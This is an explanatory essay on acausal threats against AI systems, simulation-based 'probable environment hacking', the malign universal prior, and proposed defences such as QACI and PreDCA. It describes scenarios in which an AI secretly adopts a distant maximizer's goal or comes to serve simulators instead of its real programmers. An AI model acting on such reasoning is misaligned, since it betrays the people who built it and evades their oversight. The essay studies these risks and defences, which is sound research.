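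Baumann uses three ratios to judge whether extortion is likely to work. Baumann expects it to work well only if the threatener can gain more than it can lose, the target would lose less by paying than the extra amount it would lose if the threat were carried out, and the threat hurts the target more than the threatener. Alice and Bob's case meets all three conditions. Alice's possible gain is twice her possible loss. Bob would lose $1,000 by paying, a ninth of the further $9,000 he would lose if she pressed the button. The button also does 20 times as much harm to Bob as to Alice. The table shows how changes to the example affect the two probabilities.

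| Change to the example | Threatening pays if Bob's chance of paying is above | Bob pays if the chance of Alice pressing is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 10% |
| Pressing costs Alice $5,000 | 83% | 10% |
| Alice demands $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 5% | 90% |
| The button does half the damage at half the cost | 20% | 20% |
| Bob retaliates, costing Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000 | 71% | 9% |

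A tiny demand is easy for Bob to accept but hardly worth making, because a single refusal would wipe out the gains from 50 payments. If Bob would retaliate, Alice needs the chance of payment to be more than twice as high. Baumann compares this to the Cold War, when each side could do the other enormous harm but demanding money under threat of nuclear attack would have made little sense. An AI could retaliate against a distant agent only by harming something that agent values in the AI's own region. If the agent values only paperclips, that region may contain few to destroy.

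Comparing the harm to each side is also difficult when the two sides share no measure of value such as money. A paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible, might lose a billion paperclips by carrying out a threat that makes a million people suffer. Without an exchange rate between paperclips and suffering, we can't say which loss is larger. Baumann's other two ratios avoid this problem because each compares different outcomes for the same agent.

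Bob's 10% threshold also leaves out what happens after he pays. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in encourages others to make threats, so the true cost can be much larger than the demand. If one payment led to nine more demands of $1,000, and Bob met them all, he would lose as much as if Alice had pressed the button. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* argues that extortion is effective for a single extorter with many potential victims, but that a single target facing many extorters should resist even if resisting does it great harm. Those extorters have no other victims to impress by punishing it. An AI and a distant agent could be in both situations at once, since the agent might have many AIs to threaten and the AI might have many possible threateners. This doesn't settle whether the AI could stick to a policy of refusing them all.

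A threatener might hold back for fear of becoming a target itself. If other agents reason as it does, its decision to threaten makes it more likely that they will threaten too. Suppose an agent has an equal chance of being Alice or Bob, everyone in Alice's position makes the threat and carries it out if necessary, and Bob pays 90% of the time. A payment only moves money between them, but a refusal costs the pair $10,500. The agent therefore loses $525 on average and should prefer a world without such threats. As Baumann points out, an updateless agent might stick to this conclusion even after learning that it is Alice. But the argument requires a strong correlation between the agents' decisions, and it weakens if one agent is much harder to hurt. A paperclip maximizer, for example, can't be made worse off than it would be with no paperclips, while most people think that great suffering is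 worse than nothing at all.

Alice's calculation also assumed that she would press the button. Once Bob has refused, pressing it costs her $500 and gains her nothing. If she is a causal reasoner with no reputation to protect, she won't press it. Bob can foresee this and refuse, so she has no reason to make the threat. On Earth, extorters make their threats credible by carrying out part of the threat first or building a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent that can never interact with its target can't do either.

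### Threats from agents the AI can never meet

In Arbital's example, the AI fears a paperclip maximizer and secretly adopts the maximizer's goal without ever receiving a message from it. The AI works out the demand, the penalty and the chance of punishment for itself. The demand includes secrecy because the maximizer would gain little from a change that the programmers could reverse.

The maximizer cannot physically affect anything in the AI's region, so it must threaten to do something in its own region that the AI would object to, perhaps creating people and making them suffer. An AI that cared only about its own region would be immune to the threat but would also have no reason to trade. An AI that extrapolates human values would probably care about this suffering, since many people object to suffering wherever it occurs.

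The maximizer in this scenario demands the AI's whole region. Suppose that region is worth *V* to the AI, and the threatened harm is ten times as bad as losing it. If the AI reasons like Bob and considers only this one case, it gives in when it thinks the chance of punishment is above 10%. If the maximizer demanded only 1% of *V*, the AI would give in at any chance above 0.1%. A smaller demand could therefore succeed when a demand for the whole region would fail, but the maximizer would gain much less from it and could not justify using as many resources on punishment.

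The penalty could also be far larger. If it were 1,000 times as bad as losing *V*, a 0.1% chance of it would justify total surrender. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the loss from giving in. Believing that any given threat is unlikely does little to protect an AI that simply multiplies probabilities by harms.

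One commenter on Arbital is unconcerned about an AI modelling hostile superintelligences. The commenter argues that an AI that devoted so much computing power to the task would probably also be thinking about how to think, and that its makers would have to ensure anyway that it judged its own robustness accurately. The reply is that the AI might be deliberately limited to using a fraction of its intelligence, and could then contain a model of a smaller but hostile agent with no such limit. This exchange is mainly about the modelled agent taking control of the AI, but the limit might also make the AI worse at working out which threats were genuine.

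In the best-known argument about acausal threats, the AI that carries out CEV makes the threat. In 2010, Roko, a user of the forum Less Wrong, suggested that such an AI might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them. The prospect of punishment would encourage donations and make a good future more likely. Roko thought that people who had considered this argument were especially at risk, because they were better able to model the AI, and concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. According to the wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, other users generally rejected the argument, objecting that an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people for past decisions. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the topic, which led many outsiders to assume that he believed the argument.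 He later explained that he had worried about unknown variants of it, and that an AI based on CEV obviously would not behave this way, since torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. The second point is a good answer to Roko, because an AI that punished people against humanity's extrapolated wishes would not be carrying out CEV, but it does not rule out threats from a distant agent with other values.

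### What would make such a threat credible

A distant agent that follows causal decision theory has no reason to punish a refusal, because punishment cannot change what the AI has already done. An agent that follows a logical decision theory could have a reason, because if the AI predicts it accurately, a policy of punishing refusals might lead the AI to give in. The reasoning that lets two such agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore also seems to let one of them make a credible threat. *Roko's basilisk* cautions that no one has formally shown that any logical decision theory recommends giving in to blackmail, and that being open to blackmail would count against a theory. Nor has anyone shown that these theories are safe from it.

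Yudkowsky's main objection is that an extorter would much rather bluff, since it does best when the target believes the threat and gives in, and it uses no resources on punishment. Unless the target knows the extorter well enough to tell a bluff from a real plan, the extorter gains nothing by really planning to punish. In the comments on the forum post *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a reader asks why the target must be so well informed, since punishing people might be worth the resources if it made compliance even slightly more likely.

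In Alice's case, suppose Bob would pay 40% of the time even if she was secretly bluffing. A bluff then earns her $400 on average. Being willing to press the button earns her more only if Bob then pays more than 60% of the time, so his ability to detect a bluff must raise his chance of paying by more than 20 percentage points. If pressing the button cost her $5 instead of $500, a rise of about 0.3 points would be enough. The reader is therefore right that a weak link can support a threat, provided that punishment requires few resources compared with the prize. That might well be true for a superintelligence that hoped to gain a share of another region's resources. But if Bob would behave the same way whether or not Alice was bluffing, she should always bluff.

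Humans probably know too little about any distant superintelligence to be targets for its threats. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target even if they tried. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that modelling an AI closely enough to make a specific deal with it would take something like a planet-sized brain, and that vaguely imagining the AI does not count. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is acausal extortion possible* adds that people do not even know whether other possible worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them.

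A superintelligent AI would be much better than humans at modelling other agents. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but worries that this reassurance would no longer apply once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. As with trading partners, the AI would have to infer from general theory which distant agents make threats and which would carry them out. If it were confident enough in such inferences to trade, it would have trouble dismissing threats on the grounds that it could know nothing about the agents making them.

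Perfect knowledge would not settle which agent gives way. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents that can each read and simulate the other's program. The threatener makes no threat if it foresees that the target is certain to refuse, but the target gives in if it foresees that the threatener is certain to punish a refusal. Baumann finds no obvious solution and no clear reason to think that better prediction favors either side.

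Threats might also cancel out. For every agent that would punish the AI for refusing to make paperclips, another might punish it for making them. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 15% chance that Alice will destroy his money if he refuses to pay, and an 8% chance that a rival will destroy it if he does pay. Paying reduces his chance of losing everything by only 7 percentage points, which is worth $700, so he should keep his $1,000. The threats don't have to cancel exactly to protect him, but they must be roughly similar in strength.

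Nobody has shown that threats would be balanced by opposing ones. Many agents with different goals might want the same thing from the AI, such as influence over its resources, and few would have any reason to want exactly the opposite. Competition among threateners provides some balance, since an agent that wants paperclips loses out when the AI makes gold obelisks instead. Baumann discusses "threat auctions", in which several extorters try to outbid one another with larger threats against the same target. He tentatively thinks these would work badly, because satisfying everyone would require so much of the target that refusing would look better. But since no target could satisfy them all, such an auction also makes it more likely that some extorters will carry out their threats, and this harm can occur even if the opposing threats cancel out as reasons for the AI to act.

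The need for a link between the two agents also explains why thinking about a threatener could be dangerous. If the AI never considers a particular agent, it behaves the same whether or not that agent would punish it. Punishment would then be a waste, and an agent that understood this would leave the AI alone. Once the AI models the agent accurately and lets the result affect its decision, a policy of punishment can benefit that agent. Yudkowsky made this point in his angry first response to Roko, writing that thinking about blackmailers in sufficient detail is the only thing that gives them a motive to follow through. He later asked why anyone would bother to model an extorter so well when the main effect would be to give it a reason to carry out its threats.

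An AI gives distant agents an incentive to threaten it when it both models them and is willing to respond to their threats. Modelling alone is not enough, since an AI could understand a threat perfectly and still refuse. An AI that looks for trading partners has a good reason to study what distant agents want and how they decide, and the same knowledge would let it recognize their threats. The extrapolated people might also reason about distant agents in this way, even if the AI that later acts on their conclusions does not.

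### How much value threats could destroy

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, considers whether groups with different values could reach a very good future by trading with one another. The groups share one civilization, so the paper's conclusions apply only indirectly to distant agents. Forethought is optimistic about trade because groups often want different things and could use the same resources to satisfy several of them at once. Threats could undo much of the gain from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

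Even a small share of resources could do great damage if Alice carried out such threats. Suppose 99% of all resources go to good things and 1% to harm. If a unit used for harm does as much bad as a unit used for good does good, the total is 98% of what was possible. If it does 50 times as much bad, the total falls to 49%, and at 100 times the future is worse than nothing. Harm might count for this much because it matters more morally, or because terrible things take fewer resources to produce than the good things needed to make up for them.

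Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves most of the value possible. It asks how likely such a future would be under different moral views if executed threats used up a small but meaningful share of resources. Some views put a ceiling on how good the world can be, after which extra resources add nothing. Under those views, the answer depends on whether harms reduce the total before the ceiling applies or count separately.

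| How value adds up | Chance of a mostly great future if harms don't weigh much more than goods | Chance if harms weigh much more |
|---|---|---|
| There is a ceiling, and harms are subtracted before it applies | Likely | Unlikely |
| There is a ceiling on goods, and harms count separately | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| There is no ceiling | Uncertain | Unlikely |

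Only the first combination is reassuring, because enough good things can make up for the harm and still reach the ceiling. When harms count separately, the goods reach their ceiling while the harms keep adding up, perhaps until they reach a ceiling of their own. Without a ceiling, groups may want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, so the outcome is doubtful even before anyone makes a threat.

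Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to groups with fewer scruples. An AI that serves human values might be at the same disadvantage if the extrapolated people would never allow it to threaten to cause suffering in return.

These conclusions are tentative. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth and that little has been published about them, partly because people who know the subject are reluctant to spread ideas that might make threats more likely. It still recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires large sacrifices, because most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to them. Its companion article, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, warns that prevention might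 be quite hard. One possibility is a legal system that reliably stops people from making such threats, but Forethought is not sure that every group would agree to one or that it would last. Agents in separate universes could not set up a shared court.

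## How simulated copies could change whose values are extrapolated

Threats work on an AI that already knows what it values. A distant superintelligence could also interfere earlier, while the AI is still finding out whose values it should serve. This would succeed if the AI came to believe that the superintelligence is simulating the people who give the AI instructions.

### How the attack works

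Arbital discusses "do what I mean" designs, in which the AI tries to do what its programmers really wanted. The AI presumes that its programmers are whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If such an AI concluded that it was probably a simulated copy, it would take the characters in the simulation for its programmers. These characters might behave like ordinary people in every way the AI can observe but want only paperclips on reflection. The AI could then follow its instructions perfectly, extrapolate those characters' wishes, and turn its region into paperclips.

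Arbital calls this "probable environment hacking" and expects it to work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about what causes its inputs, treating itself as part of the world it is learning about. It must expect distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in its region. And its goal must change with its beliefs about its surroundings.

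The second condition matters because the superintelligence can't send the AI anything, so the harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. As with threats, a causal reasoner would see no point in trying to influence a faraway AI, but an agent with a logical decision theory might. The AI therefore expects such an agent to run copies, and revises its beliefs about where its keystrokes come from.

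The superintelligence would use some computation and might gain control of everything the AI could reach. It would do even better if the AI expected the copies and the superintelligence never had to run them.

### The idea began as a defence

Rolf Nelson suggested using simulations in this way in 2007, first on a mailing list and then on his blog, but against hostile AIs. His plan resembled Matolcsi's later proposal to bargain with hostile AIs through simulations, except that it would penalize simulated AIs that harmed their humans instead of rewarding those that spared them. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (Nelson, 2007), he compares the plan to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga's villain, Dr. Evil, learns that someone has made a duplicate of him that will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender because he might be the duplicate, but is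 not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson suspects that Elga would not give in.

Nelson thought his plan would probably fail, and listed reasons why an AI might be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation, or it might wrongly reject that possibility. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, or evolution might have produced that assumption. The AI might make many simulated copies of itself. Its goal might concern only things outside any simulation, or might include not being manipulated by rewards and punishments.

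These weaknesses in Nelson's plan could protect an AI that serves human values. Nelson considered an AI irrational if it ignored the possibility that it was in a simulation, because AIs in its position would on average achieve more of their goals by taking that possibility seriously. But that average is a poor guide when the simulator also chooses the goals, because a copy that successfully serves simulated people who want paperclips does nothing for the people who built the original AI.

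### How likely the AI is to be a copy

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.001 probability that a simulator runs a million copies of it, and that otherwise it has no copies. The AI cannot determine from anything it observes whether it is the original.

One rule is to count all observers equally. The expected number of copies is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and there is always one original, so the AI's chance of being a copy is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

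Under another rule, the AI first assigns each world a probability, then divides it equally among the AIs in that world. The world with the simulator has a probability of 0.001 and contains a million and one AIs, a million of them copies. The AI's chance of being a copy is therefore 0.001 × 1,000,000/1,000,001, or just under 0.1%.

| Copies the simulator would run | Chance of being a copy, counting observers equally | Chance of being a copy, weighting worlds first |
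|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9999% | 0.1% |

If the AI counts observers equally, a simulator can offset the AI's doubt that the simulator exists by running more copies. Even if the AI put the chance of a simulator at one in a billion, a trillion copies would raise its chance of being a copy to 99.9%. If the AI instead assigns probabilities to worlds first, then divides each world's probability among the observers in it, its chance of being a copy can never be higher than the chance it gives to the simulator.

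The effect also depends on how the AI uses these probabilities. If it serves only the most probable cause of its inputs, the real programmers get everything while the chance of a simulation is below 50%, and nothing once it is above. If it divides its resources among the possible causes in proportion to their probability, a 0.1% chance of a simulation means the real programmers lose 0.1% of what the AI controls.

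### A failure of learning or a true belief

Christiano, who had described the attack as a security problem, discussed it with Yudkowsky on Arbital. He calls counting all observers equally a critical failure of learning. Being 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might lead an AI to make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano hopes the AI would have learned the general lesson by the hundredth time it expected to find itself in a simulation and didn't.

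How fast the AI could learn whether it is in a simulation depends on what it expects the simulator to do. Suppose it starts out 99.9% confident that it is simulated, and expects a simulator to interfere with a probability of 10% on each occasion. Each occasion without interference multiplies the odds of a simulation by 0.9, so after 66 of them the AI thinks it is more likely to be real than simulated. But if it expects the simulator to wait for one decisive moment, it learns nothing from uneventful occasions before then.

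Christiano is less worried about an AI that makes only a few such mistakes, because its makers can correct them. Arbital similarly warns against designs in which the AI's beliefs alone could lead to catastrophe. A safer design would also require a direct input that a distant agent cannot supply, such as the press of a real button. Even so, Christiano thinks it would be very hard to ensure that a few mistakes do no damage. They could occur at the same time in every part of the AI that makes predictions, and would continue until a human stepped in.

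Yudkowsky replies that the belief might be true. A superintelligence could use very few of its resources to simulate an AI that was not yet superintelligent. Bluffing would take even fewer, but if the AI could detect a bluff, the superintelligence would have a reason to run the simulations. If the belief were true, a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would leave it in place. Christiano thinks that calling such beliefs true or false takes too much philosophy for granted.

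Weighting worlds first gave the reassuring figure of 0.1% only because the AI doubted that the simulator existed. If the AI had good reasons to put the probability that the simulator exists at 0.9, it would think it was probably a copy under either rule. So Christiano's objection deals with an improbable simulator that compensates by running more copies, but not with one that the AI has good reason to expect. An AI that is better at predicting distant agents might find such reasons more easily.

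### Acting as if it were real

An AI might accept that it is probably a copy and still act as if it were the original. Suppose it wants people to flourish, and would control 10¹¹ galaxies if it were the original but almost nothing if it were a copy. Even with a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original, it would control about 10⁸ galaxies in expectation, which far outweighs anything it could do in a simulation. An updateless AI would reason this way because it chooses one policy for the original and all the copies.

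But this works only if the AI already knows what it values. Suppose its goal is to serve whoever causes its inputs, and it is 99.9% sure that a simulator's people cause them. Those people want paperclips everywhere. The AI also knows that the original will follow the same policy in the galaxies it controls. If the AI weights the possible goals by their probability, its best policy is to make paperclips wherever it can. Recognizing that the original controls far more than the copies therefore doesn't protect the original's programmers.

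The builders could tell the AI to assume that it is real while it looks for the people it serves. They would then need to define precisely which hypotheses it should ignore, which is hard to do.

### Predictions made by other agents

An extrapolation process could define human values by giving a prediction method data about a person and having it predict what they would write after long reflection. Christiano proposed a definition of this kind in 2012. He later argued that the universal prior, one natural choice of prediction method, can be manipulated.

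The universal prior assigns a probability to every string of bits. Each program that would print the string has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the program's length in bits, and the string's probability is the sum of these weights. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but the time it takes to run has no effect. To predict the next bit after seeing 0101, you would compare the probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

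*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out Christiano's argument, calling the universal prior the Solomonoff prior. A program could predict what a person will type next by simulating the person, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

That last program is roundabout, but Xu gives an example in which the roundabout way is the shortest. In a version of the programming language Python where every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times, the shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command that runs it. The program would then lose any safety feature that the modified language has and ordinary Python lacks. Similarly, the shortest accurate predictor might be a program that simulates a simple universe in which intelligent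 life evolves and makes the predictions, and that life would have its own goals.

In a simple universe that runs for long enough, living things might evolve, spread and discover that their laws of physics are simple. They would realize that programs containing them affect other people's predictions. They could work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read as its output, and take control of those parts. For a while they would send accurate predictions of our world, so that no evidence counted against them. When someone here relied on the universal prior for an important decision, they would send whatever answer served their own goals.

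Few decisions could matter more to the inhabitants of simulated universes than the choice of a superintelligence's goal. Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the universal prior to construct a goal that would control the whole future. Xu expects this goal to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a share for human values if that universe's inhabitants engage in acausal trade.

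Xu argues that a program needs no extra code to turn against its users after a period of accurate prediction. The program only describes a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe think of the strategy themselves. Xu is responding to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays accurate.

### How much weight these programs have

Xu roughly estimates the length of a program that simulates a universe with intelligent life, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. In a suitable language, the rules might take only 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life 8 more, and instructions for reading the output another 2. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. It might take a million bytes to describe the circumstances of someone using the universal prior for an important decision, and every program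 that fits the evidence has to account for those circumstances somehow. Describing a universe with scheming inhabitants would take a tiny fraction of that length.

The inhabitants can also focus on the cases they care about. The universal prior has many versions because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion of these versions would make a given universe look especially simple, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, the inhabitants could improve their position by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or about 30 to 40 bits.

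Small differences in program length have a large effect on the prediction. If the program that contains schemers is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it has 1,024 times the weight and provides 99.9% of the prediction, compared with 0.1% if it is 10 bits longer. Estimates that range from 10 to 1,000 bytes are too imprecise to show which case is closer to the truth. They make it plausible that schemers have some influence, but we can infer little from them about how much.

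An AI also could not easily protect itself by acting only when all the serious hypotheses agree. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which presents a theory of how an AI could learn about a world that contains it, discusses a case where the true hypothesis is 500 bits longer than the malign one. The true hypothesis would then be 2⁵⁰⁰ times less probable. To count it as serious, the AI would have to count every other hypothesis that improbable as serious too, and they would hardly ever all agree on an action.

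Critics also point out that nobody can compute the universal prior, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually finish. They conclude that a civilization inside one of these programs could not compute the prior or simulate anyone who did, so it could not work out how to use its influence over the prior. Real people would use a faster method, which the civilization could study but not influence, because a fast method would give little weight to a program that had to run an entire universe before making its first prediction.

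The usual reply is that manipulation doesn't require an exact calculation. An expert on a panel of ten could guess, without simulating the government, what would make it trust one adviser more than another. Favoring fast programs may still help, and Xu discusses a "speed prior" that penalizes long running times. But Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that the quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program that solves it, and that program could have goals of its own.

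The inhabitants would also have trouble knowing where to put their predictions. Nothing in their universe shows them which cells the program reads, and the simplest places to read may be beyond their reach or hold data from before life evolved. Christiano answers that honest programs have a similar problem. A program that predicts a particular camera on Earth must specify where and when to find it, which also takes many bits. The method of reading the inhabitants' universe only needs to be simple compared with honest alternatives of equal accuracy, and the inhabitants could put predictions in many likely places at once.

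If the inhabitants of a hundred equally influential universes all wanted different things, their efforts might cancel out. Xu suggests that each group could act with 1% probability and expect about a hundredth of the prize. This would be worthwhile if the prize justified the resources needed to simulate other universes, which might be enormous.

### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument. The universal prior seemed to him a sound way to weigh evidence, so if it gave significant weight to simulators, people should too, and this would hardly count as an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), he says that conversations at an agent foundations conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind.

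He was persuaded because the universal prior does not build in the assumption that its calculations take place inside the world it is predicting. Anyone making predictions about our universe is part of it, and someone who knows this won't be surprised that their data comes from an inhabited planet rather than the inside of a star. Under the universal prior, specifying that fact takes extra bits. A hypothesis about simulators can explain it in fewer bits, because simulators would be interested only in places where someone makes decisions.

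Wyeth calls our universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. He quotes Wei Dai's suggestion that Adversaria could have the same laws of physics as Predictoria but different starting conditions, and enough resources to run a trillion simulations. Wei Dai thinks each simulation could have about as much weight as the real Predictoria.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to locate the real planet in its universe, and 100 bits to locate any one of the simulations in Adversaria. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a trillion simulations together have as much weight as a single one that takes 60 bits to locate. The real planet would have more weight only if Adversaria took at least 40 more bits to describe than Predictoria's universe. Adding more simulations can never raise their combined weight above that of Adversaria as a whole, whereas there would be no such limit if the AI counted all observers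 equally.

If Adversaria interferes with its simulations just after important decisions, each such decision that passes normally is evidence that Predictoria is not in one. Wyeth argues that Predictoria should eventually learn this, although fear of Adversaria could affect it for many years. Wei Dai is less hopeful, since the simulators could keep starting new simulations that include everything Predictoria has seen so far.

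Wyeth also lists many conditions that Adversaria would have to meet. It must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have vast computing power and care a great deal about influencing other mathematical universes, though Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes. Predictoria must be computable, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth no longer sees an obvious flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

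### Why another prior may not help

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi thinks the problem does not depend on the universal prior, because a more general argument leads to the same conclusion. If so, real AIs, which cannot use the universal prior, could still have the problem. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, agrees that the problem is general and uses a story to explain why in her review of Xu's post.

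A being wakes up with no memories, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It wants to help whoever summoned it, and quickly learns how. But it keeps wondering why it is itself and not one of the wizards or a passing milkmaid. It works out which simple universes would contain civilizations inclined to simulate the world it is in, and realizes that they would focus on its own point of view. If the wizards' world is a simulation, its laws are no easier to explain, but the being's place in it is easier to explain. The being decides that the simulators are its true summoners, and sets out to serve them instead.

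Kosoy blames the combination of three features: the being prefers simple explanations, it is clever enough to reason about other universes, and it is "Cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses have to account directly for its own observations and actions. Any capable AI would prefer simple explanations, and Kosoy thinks it would be dangerous to rely on an AI not being clever enough to reason about other universes. She concludes that a robust defence probably has to remove the Cartesian feature.

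One commenter doubts that a mind like ours would behave like the being in the story. The commenter argues that people learn to care about the particular person in front of them, and says no theory about other universes would justify stabbing a family member. An AI could have similar attachments and could stop to ask for guidance whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replies that people already do strange things because they expect gods to reward or punish them. She adds that an AI that stopped at every slight conflict would never get anything done, while one that tolerated small conflicts would side with the simulators, because the simulation hypothesis would seem overwhelmingly more probable.

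The commenter also asks whether Kosoy would side with the simulators if she studied the question long enough. If she wouldn't, an AI that reasoned as she does should be safe too. An AI that learned to reason from people might well share their resistance to siding with the simulators, but no one knows whether that resistance would last once the theory made successful predictions. Kosoy imagines a theory that explained the exact values of physical constants when nothing else could.

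### QACI and false answers

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", is Tamsin Leake's proposal for defining an AI's goal mathematically. A person opens a file containing a random question and later saves an answer in another file. The AI must work out what the person would have written if the first file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. That hypothetical answer, a piece of mathematics, becomes the AI's goal.

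The mathematical definition has to locate the two files among all the universes a computer could simulate. Leake describes two ways this could fail. The definition might pick out something that isn't really the file, so that changing the question produces meaningless results. Or an adversary might fill its part of the universe with false questions and answers that are easier to find than the real ones. The adversary could be a remote alien, or the AI itself trying to make its job easier. Leake's remedy is to find the first instance of the AI and consider only questions and answers from before then. Forgeries the AI made after its launch would then not change its goal, even if they filled almost everything within its reach.

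Leake and Persson turn this into formulas. They identify the right world using two large data files, one recorded before the question and one after it but before the AI's launch. For each way of reading the files, they keep only the closest moment at which it works, so that an adversary's later forgeries don't count. The answer must also carry a signature, a code that takes a lot of computation to produce from the question and answer. This makes a reading method less likely to yield an answer that nobody wrote.

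These rules work well against later forgeries in the same universe. But an adversary could store a forgery in a form that a simpler method can read. And a simulator in another universe could reproduce the whole history, with the question, the signed answer and the AI's launch in the right order. Checking the order of events would not expose the simulation, so the result would again depend on how many bits each hypothesis takes to describe. Leake and Persson consider giving the AI a goal about the state of the world, in the hope that it would disregard simulations in which it can affect very little. They say it isn't clear how to do this or whether it would help much, and an AI that doesn't yet know whose goal to adopt could not rely on it.

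### PreDCA and the search for the user

Kosoy's own proposal, PreDCA, tries to remove the Cartesian feature. Soto (2022) explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* that the AI would view the world from outside, with no special place for itself. It would treat a program as running in the world if a different output from that program would physically change the world. The AI would then find the person it serves in the three steps that give the proposal its name: precursor detection, classification and assistance.

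The AI first looks for precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, and perhaps a cat that could have chewed through the power cable or a distant alien civilization that could have invaded Earth long ago. The AI then classifies the precursors to find its user. It might look for an agent whose actions can affect it very quickly because they are in the same room, and use a rough model of human thinking to exclude nonhumans.

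The AI infers what the user wants from what the user did before the AI existed, so that it gains nothing by changing their preferences afterwards. It looks for a simple goal that explains their choices. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, "pick red things" is a better explanation than a list of the four items in order.

If the AI views the world from outside, it no longer has to explain why it is this particular observer, which should remove one advantage of the simulation hypothesis. But Soto warns that some simulation hypotheses will still be much simpler than our world. In a simulation, the simulator counts as a precursor because it could have prevented the AI from existing. The AI's makers would then have to rely on the classification step to reject the simulator.

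Soto is not confident that the AI's makers could rule out simulators. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a rough model of human thinking would not be enough, because the AI would consider a vast number of possible simulators, including some that closely resemble humans. The AI needs to search this widely to find the truth about its world, so its makers would have to remove the dangerous hypotheses without losing the correct one. Soto sees little reason to think this is easier than searching directly for a safe AI program, though he describes PreDCA as probably the most serious attempt to make something like CEV workable.

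He also argues that the test for running programs may count programs that aren't running. One program might be looking for a proof that a mathematical system is consistent, and another for a proof that it isn't. Changing the result of one would logically change the result of the other, so the test may count both even if only one is running. The test detects programs that the world contains information about, whether or not they run there, so it might also count a distant agent that someone in our world had merely predicted.

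In a forum exchange, Soto asked whether a simulator could make itself appear closer to the AI than the real user does. Kosoy replied that a simulation must reproduce everything the AI observes, including the user's responses to it, or the evidence would rule the simulation out. The simulator therefore can't slow those responses enough to disqualify the user. She was more concerned that the simulator might simulate the user so crudely that the AI no longer recognized them as an agent. The simulator might then be the only candidate left.

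Soto also doubted that any procedure could guard against so many kinds of attack. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols are provably secure against every attack in a vast space. This shows that variety alone doesn't make a defence impossible. But a cryptographic proof starts by stating exactly what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, and it usually assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. For PreDCA, an equivalent statement would have to define a human user in terms that no simulator could satisfy. Kosoy hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem, or at least a well-supported conjecture. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of this research, renames the proposal "Physicalist Superimitation" and calls it a hypothesized protocol. In a later note on the overview, she says that there are still more problems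 ready to work on than researchers available.

### A prior without simulators

An AI's makers might also give it an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests they could do this using "metacosmology", a proposed field that would study the simple laws that give rise to intelligent life, the goals such life tends to have, and the resources it can command. The results would show which simulations are most likely. How much a superintelligent AI knows about metacosmology would determine how far potential simulators could influence it.

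If an AI refuses to believe that simulated copies of itself exist, its refusal would help to make it right, because there is no point in copying an AI that ignores simulators, just as there is no point in threatening one that ignores threats. The refusal therefore wouldn't make the AI safe only by making it ignorant.

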